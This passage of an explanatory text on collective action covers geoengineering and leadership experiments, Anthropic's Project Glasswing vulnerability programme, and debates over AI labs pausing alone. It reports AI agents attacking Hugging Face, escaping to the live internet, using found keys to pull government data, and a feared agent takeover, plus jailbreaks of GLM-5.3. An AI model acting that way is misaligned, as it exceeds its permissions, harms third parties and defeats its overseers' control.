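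Every round, each team received 150 tokens, worth €0.75, and decided how many units of "production", which represented cooling, to add. Each unit cost the team 4 tokens. Each team also lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the group's total was above or below the team's ideal total. In groups of six teams, the ideal total was 2 for two teams, 6 for two and 10 for two.

The two teams that wanted a total of 10 units of cooling gained 6 tokens from each extra unit up to that total. But raising the total from 6 to 7 helped only those two teams and hurt the other four, so 6 was the best total for the group. The total averaged 9.8. The teams that wanted the most cooling supplied 86 percent of the cooling, and the group earned 82 percent of its possible maximum.

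In other sessions, teams could also pay to cancel cooling. The average total was then 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but the group earned only 34 percent of what it could have earned. The table shows each team's average earnings in tokens per round.

| Cooling the team wanted | Cooling only | Cooling and cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

Teams wasted tokens by working against each other, as the theory of counter-geoengineering predicts, but they lost more because the total was unstable. It hit 6 in only about 4 percent of rounds, and was zero or below in 23 percent and 15 or above in 16 percent. Abatayo and colleagues think that many teams avoided extreme moves to keep the conflict from escalating, which made the total harder for everyone to guess. The swings shrank with practice but never disappeared. If the planet's temperature swung like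 this while governments learned to predict each other, the harm would be serious.

The teams that wanted the least cooling also earned less when they could counter it. Threatening to do so might still be useful in a negotiation, but the game did not allow negotiation.

In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) let teams pay others to cool less. They used the earlier sessions for comparison, with 264 students in all. In one version, any team could offer any other up to 150 tokens for a stated amount of production. In a simpler version, only teams that wanted less cooling could make offers, which they chose from a short menu.

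| | Average cooling | Share of possible earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 9.8 | 82% |
| Free offers | 9.5 | 85% |
| Short menu | 8.2 | 88% |

The improvement with free offers was too small to distinguish from chance, and the payoffs help explain why. Bringing the total down from 10 to 6 costs the two most eager teams a combined 64 tokens, net of what they save on production. The reduction is worth 40 tokens to each of the other four teams, so none of them would pay the full 64 alone, but any two could share the payment and come out ahead. This is the middle range of the cost test, where each possible partner would rather let others pay. With six teams, even the short menu led to payments in only 28 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent in pairs.

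Many offers were also too low to accept, or were for something that did not benefit the team making them. Ghidoni and colleagues conclude from comparing the two versions that the shorter menu helped more than letting teams pool their offers. Negotiators who want to pay a free driver to hold back may therefore do better to start with a few standard terms.

A separate worry is that people will cut emissions less if they expect geoengineering to protect them. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) tested this in a game that varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Players generally cooperated more on emission cuts when geoengineering was available, but they cut less as it became more effective and its effects more certain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to cut less, while those it would hurt cut more to reduce its role.

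The result suggests that an uncertain and frightening technology may encourage emission cuts, while a proven one could replace some of them. Expectations about other people may matter too. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* cites an experiment by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) which, according to its title, found that "anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation".

### Leading by example

In the usual leadership game, one player contributes to a shared fund before the others decide. In a typical four-player version, each token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to every player. The group receives 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player gives nothing no matter what the leader does.

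*Leading by Example With and Without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2007) found that people gave more when one member went first, and more still when that leader could exclude a member from the group. This power resembles the ozone treaty's trade bans. Groups with leaders did much better, but when groups had to agree on whether to have one, only a minority managed to agree.

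Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003), in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, asked players to choose how much to invest in something that harmed the group, as polluting industries do. Followers invested 13 percent less when a leader had set a good example. A leader that produces 10 percent of the world's emissions would still need many followers, and much larger responses, to solve the problem.

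Followers may copy a leader because they want to return a favour, or because they think the leader knows something they don't. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games*, separated the two explanations in a two-player game. Having one player contribute first raised contributions when only that player knew how valuable they were, but made no difference to the total when both players knew.

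Güth and colleagues found an effect with publicly known payoffs, so information can't be the whole explanation. Information may still matter a lot outside the laboratory. For example, other companies may have inferred from DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs how soon substitutes would be ready.

These games also leave out two reasons for followers to contribute less. A contributed token is worth the same no matter how much others have given, so followers have no reason to cut back as country 2 does in Hoel's model. Leakage cannot occur either, because the games have no market.

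### From students to states and companies

A researcher quoted in EIEE's *The human factor limits hope of climate fixes* compares such games to the wind tunnels in which engineers test new aircraft. (Two of the cooling experiment's authors work at EIEE.) The comparison is fair when the aim is to find design faults. If only 28 percent of cases end in a payment when the rules are simple and all the money is available, there is reason to doubt a complicated treaty based on side payments. But engineers have well-tested rules for scaling up from a model to a full-sized aeroplane, and nobody has such a rule for applying results from €20 games to a $25 billion national stake.

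Small sums matter because participants lose little by being generous or careless, though they don't directly invalidate the theory, whose predictions depend on the ratio of cost to benefit. Large groups did well in the volunteer's dilemma partly because some people volunteered against their own interest, which a student can do for €5. A finance ministry is unlikely to approve a $325 million spacecraft by mistake or for the pleasure of helping, so the good record of large groups may be the result that transfers least well to governments.

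Other features of the laboratory make failure more likely than it would be among states. Governments can talk, sign contracts and remember who let them down, whereas most of these players could not communicate with other teams, and some met new partners every round. No team in the cooling game could impose sanctions or threaten an attack, though Abatayo and colleagues say such measures might restrain a free driver. They also note that the regions likely to suffer most from warming are poor, while all the teams in the game had equal budgets. Pairs of students resemble a government slightly more than single students do, but neither has voters or an opposition party.

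Diekmann's game leaves out the competition that companies face. A volunteer in the game pays the cost once and still receives the full benefit, but a company that gives up a dangerous product may leave its rivals with more money to expand.

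## Project Glasswing: one AI company finds the flaws, many others must fix them

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. The model was unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a computer. Anthropic thought that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave access to only about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

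The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Anthropic also used the model to scan *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and companies everywhere build on it.

### From a suspected flaw to a protected computer

Finding a flaw protects nobody until several other people have done their part:

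1. **Candidate.** The model reports something that looks like a flaw and estimates how serious it is.
2. **Confirmation.** People reproduce the problem to check that it is real. Six outside security firms do most of this work for Anthropic.
3. **Report.** The finder privately tells the *maintainer*, the person or team responsible for the program.
4. **Patch.** The maintainer writes a correction and releases it.
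5. **Installation.** Users update their copies. Until they do, their computers are still exposed.

By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days. If the maintainer releases a patch within that time, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch so users can update first.

### The partners' own software

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two highest grades, in their first month, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

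Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total, but public records suggest that they fixed many. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually announce a flaw in their own product together with its patch.

### Open-source software

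Progress was much slower in open-source software. The table shows how many flaws had reached each step by 22 May and by 2 November. The first column comes from Anthropic's May update, the second from SecurityWeek and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the third from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Step | High or critical, May | All severities, May | All severities, November |
|---|---|---|---|
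| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count | No count |

The reports include suspected flaws that Anthropic sent without a human check, sometimes at the maintainer's request. There were 1,129 of these in May and 3,225 in November, and some will turn out not to be flaws.

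Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches in May. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. By November maintainers had patched 12 percent of the reported flaws, up from 6 percent. But reports had arrived much faster than patches, so the number of unpatched flaws had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

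Critics often quote a lower figure for patches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixes. That number comes from Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings that is updated infrequently, in batches. Garrity's search of public records found 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. Even the dashboard's figure of 629 is less than 2% of the nearly 38,000 candidates.

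Nobody knows how many users have installed the patches. Flaws that attackers already exploit typically take three months to patch, according to the credit rating agency Moody's, so users may not have updated quickly.

### Why more finding does not bring more protection

Finding a flaw is close to a best-shot good, because only one finder has to succeed. Anthropic found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers needed to write only one patch, but every device with the old version still needs the update.

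Project Glasswing does not fit this pattern perfectly, because no model finds every flaw and a second finder may notice what the first one missed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also pointed out in June that researchers could find many of the same flaws without Mythos.

Over time, the slowest step limits how many flaws are closed. If a₁ to a₅ are the numbers of flaws that each of the five steps can handle in a month, the number closed per month is at most

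min(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅)

Between May and November, the open-source programme produced about 2,800 new candidate flaws a month. People checked about 830 a month, Anthropic reported about 650, and maintainers patched about 100. The true patching rate may be somewhat higher, because patches come later than reports and some go unannounced. Anthropic also prioritises the most serious flaws, so these patches probably matter more than average. Still, maintainers would have patched about 100 a month even if Anthropic had doubled the number of candidates, so extra help with checking and patching would have protected more people than extra scanning.

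Companies that repair their own code move much faster. In May Anthropic began offering business customers Claude Security, a tool that uses a weaker, publicly available model to find flaws and propose fixes. Customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Patching resembles an aggregate-effort good for society as a whole, since each patch protects the users of one program. But it is closer to a weakest-link good for a single organisation, because an attacker may need only one way in. If a hospital runs 50 programs that have each had a serious flaw, and each has a 95 percent chance of being up to date, the chance that all 50 are is about 8 percent. For this reason Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at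 login.

### How long the head start lasted

Restricting Mythos could help only while attackers had nothing comparable. A rival company caught up almost at once. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both tested in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. By June OpenAI had a specialised version that beat Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on key tests. But both companies kept control of their models and require organisations to register before using the most capable ones for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

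An *open-weight* model offers no such control. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy, remove its safeguards and pass it on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. In July 2026 the best open models AISI had tested performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier.

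In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 was well behind, with 54.4 percent to Mythos 5's 78. Z.ai also reported using the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai thought the model dangerous enough to delay publishing its weights, but only by two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

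Anthropic researchers then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in attackers' hands. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic was judging a competitor's product, but Irregular, an outside security company, also found the model strong. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

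If GLM-5.3 marks the end of the head start, defenders had about 20 weeks from the announcement of Glasswing. The usual disclosure schedule takes up nearly all of that. For a flaw reported on the first day, the process would have taken just over 19 weeks if the maintainer used the full 90 days to fix it and users then had 45 days to update. On the same schedule, the process for a flaw reported in June would have run past the end of the head start.

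Anthropic has since shortened its schedule. From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, then wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw can't be expected to stay secret for months. The new schedule takes about 60 days for a serious flaw, so with another 20-week head start, maintainers and users could deal with serious flaws reported in the first 11 weeks before the head start ended.

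When several companies hold the same dangerous ability, their restraint protects others only until the first of them releases it. If company i would release at time tᵢ, the protection ends at

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Anthropic could raise its own t as high as it liked, but it could not control Z.ai's. Anthropic also kept developing stronger models throughout, so the case is not direct evidence about a company that stops development.

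The end of the head start did not bring an immediate disaster. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, although a month is a short time and attackers seldom reveal their tools.

### Moonshot's partial restraint

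Another Chinese company, Moonshot, made a different choice in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. The company published the new model's weights on 4 November.

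Leaving material out of training should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. AISI says such refusals are often easy to remove once someone has the weights. But a skilled group could still train Kimi on the missing material, and an attacker could also use GLM-5.3, which was already public. Moonshot's decision therefore probably protected few people in the short run. It would matter more if every developer of open models did the same, and if each removed more than a sixth of the gain.

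Once attackers can download a capable model, keeping a similar one from the public mainly holds back defenders. Anthropic widened access in June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and again in October, when it merged the project with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

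### Who gets protected first

Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could look for flaws in their own software first. In *Project Glasswing*, Johnston (2026) lists access among the main concerns about the project. The usual defence of this selection is that the partners' software runs almost everywhere, so if Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village school gets the same patch as a large bank. This is a good argument for widely used programs but a poor one for software that only one organisation depends on, such as a water company's own control system. Anthropic consulted the US government before admitting the second group, which spanned more than 15 countries, but the people whose software was left until later had no say in the decision.

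Outsiders also found it hard to check Anthropic's claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), objected that the company was asking people to trust it while it withheld the details. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would have put users in danger, so for each finding in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the finding's details. When it later releases the details, anyone can compute the code again and check that the details haven't changed. The hash can't show whether the flaw was serious, or whether Anthropic chose its partners well.

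### Overloaded maintainers

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. At that rate, a volunteer who received ten at once and patched them one at a time would need 20 weeks, the full length of the head start.

False reports waste some of this time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Garrity, 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a decision. The dashboard's 94 percent rate of confirmed flaws is far better, but it isn't directly comparable, because security firms rather than maintainers decide what counts, and they include real flaws that a maintainer may decline to fix. Garrity links the curl reports to OSS Scanner,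 a free service that sends findings to maintainers without human review.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic launched that service in October because its own reviewers could not keep up. Maintainers choose whether to join, and Anthropic says it agrees on a manageable pace with them before sending any project a large batch. It also supplies a proposed patch where it can. The shorter deadlines will still add to the pressure on maintainers. Longer deadlines would ease that pressure, but they would also leave users exposed for longer to flaws that someone else may already have found.

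There is some support for Anthropic's worry about rediscovery in the ledger, where the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Garrity regards this as a failure of the project, since Anthropic left findings waiting while others reported the same flaws. Some of the duplicates may also be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

### What Anthropic gained

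Anthropic had a commercial interest in emphasising the danger, because the publicity could help it sell Claude Security. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was mostly marketing, because the company announced thousands of serious flaws while giving little evidence. He also says that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time. Garrity's employer also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells information about vulnerabilities.

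AISI's tests and Mozilla's 271 fixes show that the model's ability was real, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to it. A company that profits from reducing a shared risk isn't necessarily doing less good, as DuPont's substitutes for CFCs illustrate. But Anthropic may have more incentive to find flaws, which it can sell as a service, than to support the unpaid work of fixing them. At the launch, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

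## An AI developer that pauses alone

When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market, it went on training stronger models. A company can go further and stop training too, for a few weeks or until it considers the next model safe. It needs no one's agreement to reduce the harm that its own systems might do. But the total risk from all *frontier developers*, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, also depends on what its rivals do.

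As with the unilateralist's curse, the danger grows with the number of actors. If five developers each have an independent 4 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will is 18.5 percent. If one of them stops, the total falls to 15.1 percent. But its customers, investors and researchers may move to the other four. If that raises each one's chance of causing a disaster from 4 to 5 percent, the total returns to 18.5 percent, and leakage has cancelled the benefit of the pause. The total can even end up higher than before the pause if the company that stops was the most careful one, because it was causing little of the risk and its safety research may have been helping the others.

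### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026, both times because of its own systems. On 18 August, it explained the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI agents had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the pause covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success, and was to last two weeks.

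The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training reached the live internet, although OpenAI's safety argument for the run assumed that it could not. OpenAI stopped that run. It then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and retested the system, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. Training resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

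Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced this pause hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer. Its agents had found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, and had reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The information was public in both cases, but nobody had asked the agents to do either.

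OpenAI needed no rival's consent for either pause, because the danger came from its own agents and its own staff could repair the safeguards. It also had a selfish reason to pause, because a delay of about 11 days would harm it much less than an accident would. A company whose agents attack other people's computers can expect lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation, so it suffers a good part of the harm from its own accidents.

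The pauses did not fix the same fault at other companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. Each company would then have to make its own repair. OpenAI treats the overall pace of AI as a different matter. In June it argued in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, rather than any single lab, should decide how fast AI advances.

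### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally committed the company to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. If Anthropic had kept this commitment whatever its rivals did, it would have risked falling behind them.

However, the October 2024 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed the same danger level, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

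In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still says it would hold back if it had a significant lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

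The old policy's escape clause already let Anthropic continue if a reckless rival was about to reach the same point, so this change is smaller than it looks. But under the old policy Anthropic had to stop unless a rival's behaviour justified continuing, and under the new one it continues unless it is clearly ahead. That difference matters to any rival that would have held back if Anthropic did. Anthropic's reason for the change also assumes that nobody would have followed its example, and whether others would follow is the main question in any decision to stop alone.

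In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing everyone down together, rather than asking their employers to stop.

### Amodei's three steps

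That September, Amodei (2026) took up the signatories' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatical collective. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

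The plan has three steps, each of which needs more actors than the one before.

| Step | Who must take part | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company | One company at a time | Evaluators had started work with Anthropic |
| Common safety standards and limits on pace | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with government help | Public support from several company heads, and an outline for a law |
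| Global coordination | The United States, its allies and authoritarian states, above all China | A US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators come from a group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working alongside their staff. One company can do this alone, but much of the value comes later, when developers try to agree on a limit, because rivals are unlikely to accept one that nobody can check.

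The second step has a legal problem because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. But the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the idea on the day the essay appeared (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Two days earlier, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had opposed slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to the developers, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

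Governments did not go as far. Condon reports that in late September President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information on AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, has since recommended that the whole industry adopt measures similar to embedded evaluators.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress make much of this compulsory. The proposal would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI systems may build their own successors. A law would remove the legal obstacle to the second step, because companies that obey the same rule don't need an agreement with one another. It would not bind developers in China. Amodei still calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible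 and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend) and to protect its weights better against theft. Unlike OpenAI, it was not responding to an incident. A reader noted in a comment below the post that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work.

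Delaying one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous AI by only two or three days, according to the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, who writes for the group, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. One likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so the January run can use whatever the company has learned since November.

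A *waiting period*, during which a new model may not help to develop its successors, is less conspicuous and might achieve more. Anthropic is experimenting with one of 14 days, while Amodei's proposed law would start at 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of the effect if developers kept to the rule for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
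|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period slows the feedback from one generation of models to the next, so its effect adds up over several generations. The estimates come from wide distributions, and the longer period assumes a start in January 2027 and no exemption for small improvements. Lifland welcomes both measures but thinks they are far too weak.

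### How long the leads are

How long a company can pause without being overtaken depends on its *lead*, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is therefore a large part of any single company's lead.

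*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is less optimistic about Anthropic's position and expects the company to end up with less than a month to spend on alignment when it matters most. This is one forum writer's forecast. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the AISI tests described in the previous section, which cover only hacking. In those tests, the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in July 2026.

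Leads can also shrink without anyone slowing down. A follower that needs six months to reach the leader's present level will need only two if AI tools triple its speed. If somebody steals the leader's model weights, the lead disappears at once, so Anthropic's security work may protect its lead more than a six-week delay would reduce it. Developers also keep their newest models private for a while, so each has to guess how close the others are.

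### The argument over stopping alone

A sharper dispute began on 31 October 2026, when the essayist Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, attacked the idea that a company should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander divides the idea into three claims about those who take the danger seriously: a company must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it; employees, including those who work on safety, should quit; and a country should ban or tightly restrict AI even if others don't.

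Alexander also wants a global pause, preferably for decades, and calls this Plan A. The disagreement is about what to do if it fails. Plan C, Alexander's fallback, works like this:

1. Companies that care about alignment stay as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When their systems are close to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, they agree among themselves to stop.
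3. They spend their joint lead on alignment research, with the help of these very advanced systems.
4. They release an AI that they hope is aligned just before the first careless developer catches up.

Suppose companies A and B are careful and company C is careless, with A six months ahead of C and B four months ahead of C. If A pauses alone, B reaches A's level in two months. If A and B agree to pause together, no one reaches that level until C does, in six months. Their agreement triples the time for safety work, and C doesn't have to join it. Amodei estimates that a pact among all the American frontier companies could gain 6 to 12 months this way.

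Alexander thinks careful companies should wait to use their lead until their systems are nearly superintelligent, because alignment research on those systems will teach them more than research on weaker ones. Amodei similarly argues that pausing in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own.

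Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. Decker argues that a company can afford expensive precautions only if it has a lead and some market power, and that if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. Decker also thinks that for at least three years, AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the essay, though Decker says the views are independent.

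Plan C leaves little room for error because the careful companies have to know how fast C is moving. If they release too early, they lose time for safety work, and if they wait too long, C releases first. Alexander accepts that the plan is dangerous and defends it only because it is hard to think of a better one without a global pause. By some estimates, the plan also gains too little time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, no American company's current lead would be enough. Even with enough time, the released AI would still have to keep later developers from causing the same danger.

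Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied two days later in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and that people should prepare for its failure, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he argues that the world can prepare for both plans without every person or company doing so. He also doubts that calls to stop do Plan C much harm. A whole company closing down might hurt it, but a few more resignations or warnings could well help both plans.

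Part of this dispute is about whether racing uses up time. If a careful company speeds up to gain two months on its rivals, but its new methods spread and bring superintelligence two months closer for everyone, it can pause for two months longer but has to do so two months sooner. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In his account, the benefit is that a leading company can get its rivals to copy good safety practices, for instance when job candidates mention those practices as a reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company can also set this example from second place, as Amodei admits.

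### When stopping alone lowers the total risk

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but invented ones can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if every developer races, 5 percent if they all pause, and 25 percent if only the careful company pauses, because less careful companies then take the lead.

Let p be the chance that the others follow when the careful company stops. The risk is then

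0.05p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 − 0.20p

Stopping alone lowers the risk from 20 percent if p is greater than 25 percent. For example, it lowers the risk to 15 percent if p is 50 percent, but raises it to 23 percent if p is 10 percent.

More generally, let the risk be r₀ if all race, r₁ if all pause and r₂ if only the careful company stops. Provided that r₂ is larger than r₀, stopping alone helps when

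p > (r₂ − r₀) / (r₂ − r₁)

The answer depends heavily on how much worse the race becomes without the careful company.

| Risk if only the careful company stops | Chance of being followed that justifies stopping |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Any |
| 22% | More than 12% |
| 25% | More than 25% |
| 30% | More than 40% |
| 35% | More than 50% |

People who think the careful company is hardly safer than the rest belong near the top of the table. They can favour stopping even if they expect almost nobody to follow. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that careful companies make a large difference, so its position is further down the table.

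The calculation also assumes that a shared pause greatly reduces the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint from progress on safety and from the ability to judge how large the risk is. Restraint without the other two mostly postpones the danger. If all the companies paused but learned so little that the risk fell only from 20 to 17 percent, the careful company would need a more than 62 percent chance that the others would follow.

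Alexander's case becomes stronger if a company that stays in the race can still help to bring about an agreement later. Let q be the chance that everyone pauses by agreement even though no company stopped first. Racing then carries a risk of 0.20 − 0.15q, and stopping alone is better only when

p > 0.25 + 0.75q

If q is 20 percent, p has to exceed 40 percent. A company that has stopped might lose the money and influence it needs to push for such an agreement. Critics of this argument would answer that a company that keeps racing while calling for a pause makes the agreement less likely, which lowers q.

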